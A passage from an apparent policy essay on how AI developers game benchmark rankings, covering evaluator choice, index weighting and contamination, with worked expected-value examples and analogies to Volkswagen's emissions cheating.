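Developers can optimise for an outside evaluator's ranking, as has already happened with Arena. They have more reason to game a ranking if buyers trust it. One example from Arena is Meta's special version of Llama 4. Another is a 2025 post, cited by Hays and colleagues, in which Alibaba's cloud business advertised its model's top rankings on the site.

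Other industries have had the same problem for longer. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists several products that passed tests by behaving differently in them. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily polluted less. Some smartphones speed up when they run common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other companies' ink during tests, then rejected it months later after a software update. In these cases outside testing moved the deception from the company's claims into the product. Volkswagen's software relied on recognising a standard laboratory procedure, and measurements on ordinary roads helped expose the deception. The AI equivalent of those road measurements is to test models on work like what customers send them.

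Having several indices would also reduce the incentive to game them. Suppose that buyers divide their attention equally among five, each with its own secret tasks. In the example at the start of this section, gaming one index would then bring in only $2 million, against a cost of $1 million and an expected loss of $5 million. Gaming all five would bring in the full $10 million and cost $5 million, but if each index carried an independent 10% chance of exposure, the total chance would be 41% and the expected loss $20.5 million. Gaming would lose money in both cases, even though no evaluator had become better at detecting it. The calculation fails if the indices share their tasks, because one effort would then raise all the scores. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both draw on public benchmarks, so their indices probably overlap partly.

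### Lenient evaluators and influence over test design

A developer that can choose its evaluator can choose one that is less likely to catch gaming. If one evaluator would catch it 30% of the time and another 10%, the developer in the example will hire the second and game the benchmark. The stricter evaluator deters no one because it isn't hired. Current laws don't prevent this, since they generally let the developer pick.

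A developer's choice of evaluator matters most for tests that need the developer's cooperation, such as searches of training data, and less for ordinary benchmarks, which anyone can run on a model that is on sale. For tests that need cooperation, randomly assigning evaluators, as an experiment in Gujarat did with pollution auditors, would stop evaluators from winning work by being lenient. Buyers could also treat a developer's refusal of a strict evaluator as a bad sign, but only if they knew about it.

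Developers can try to influence the test itself. Esposito and Zhang argue that a company's incentive to do this grows with the importance of the result. The method is attractive because it involves no cheating that anyone could expose. Suppose a model leads its rival by 10 points in programming and trails by 2 points in everything else. If programming counts for 20% of an index, the model leads overall by 0.4 points. If its developer persuades the evaluator that programming deserves 30%, the lead grows to 1.6 points without any change to the model.

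Developers' advice to evaluators may be correct, because developers know a great deal about how people use their models. OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Pro was useful even though its own model was behind on that benchmark. Evaluators should listen to such advice, but they should also publish it, fix the weights before they see any results, and show how the ranking would change under other reasonable weights. If first place depends on whether a weight is 20% or 30%, readers will then know not to take it very seriously.

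### When optimising for a benchmark is progress

Developers often say that preparing for a good benchmark makes a better model. This is sometimes true, for instance when the benchmark consists of realistic work, and evaluators should want it to be true. Even the model versions that Godey and colleagues deliberately contaminated did better on some benchmarks whose questions were not in the final stage of training, though that stage also contained other useful material.

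A developer with limited staff may have to choose between gaming a benchmark and improving its model, so the profit from honest improvement also affects whether gaming is worthwhile. Suppose the developer could earn the same $10 million from a real improvement that costs $7 million. Gaming is then worthwhile only if its expected profit exceeds the $3 million from honest work, so a 12% chance of exposure is enough to deter it, instead of 18%. If the real improvement costs only $4 million, a 6% chance is enough. An evaluator can therefore reduce gaming by making honest work easier, for example by publishing practice tasks and detailed reports of where each model failed, while keeping the scored questions secret.

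The defence is weakest when a developer gives no evidence of benefit outside the benchmark, since some gains, such as those from soft contamination, mostly don't carry over to other tasks. A developer that believes its preparation was useful can show this by letting outsiders test the model on new tasks of the same kind. If the model has improved by 10 points on the benchmark, customers have little to complain about when it has also improved by 8 on the new tasks, but if it has improved by only 1, they have paid for preparation that barely helps them.
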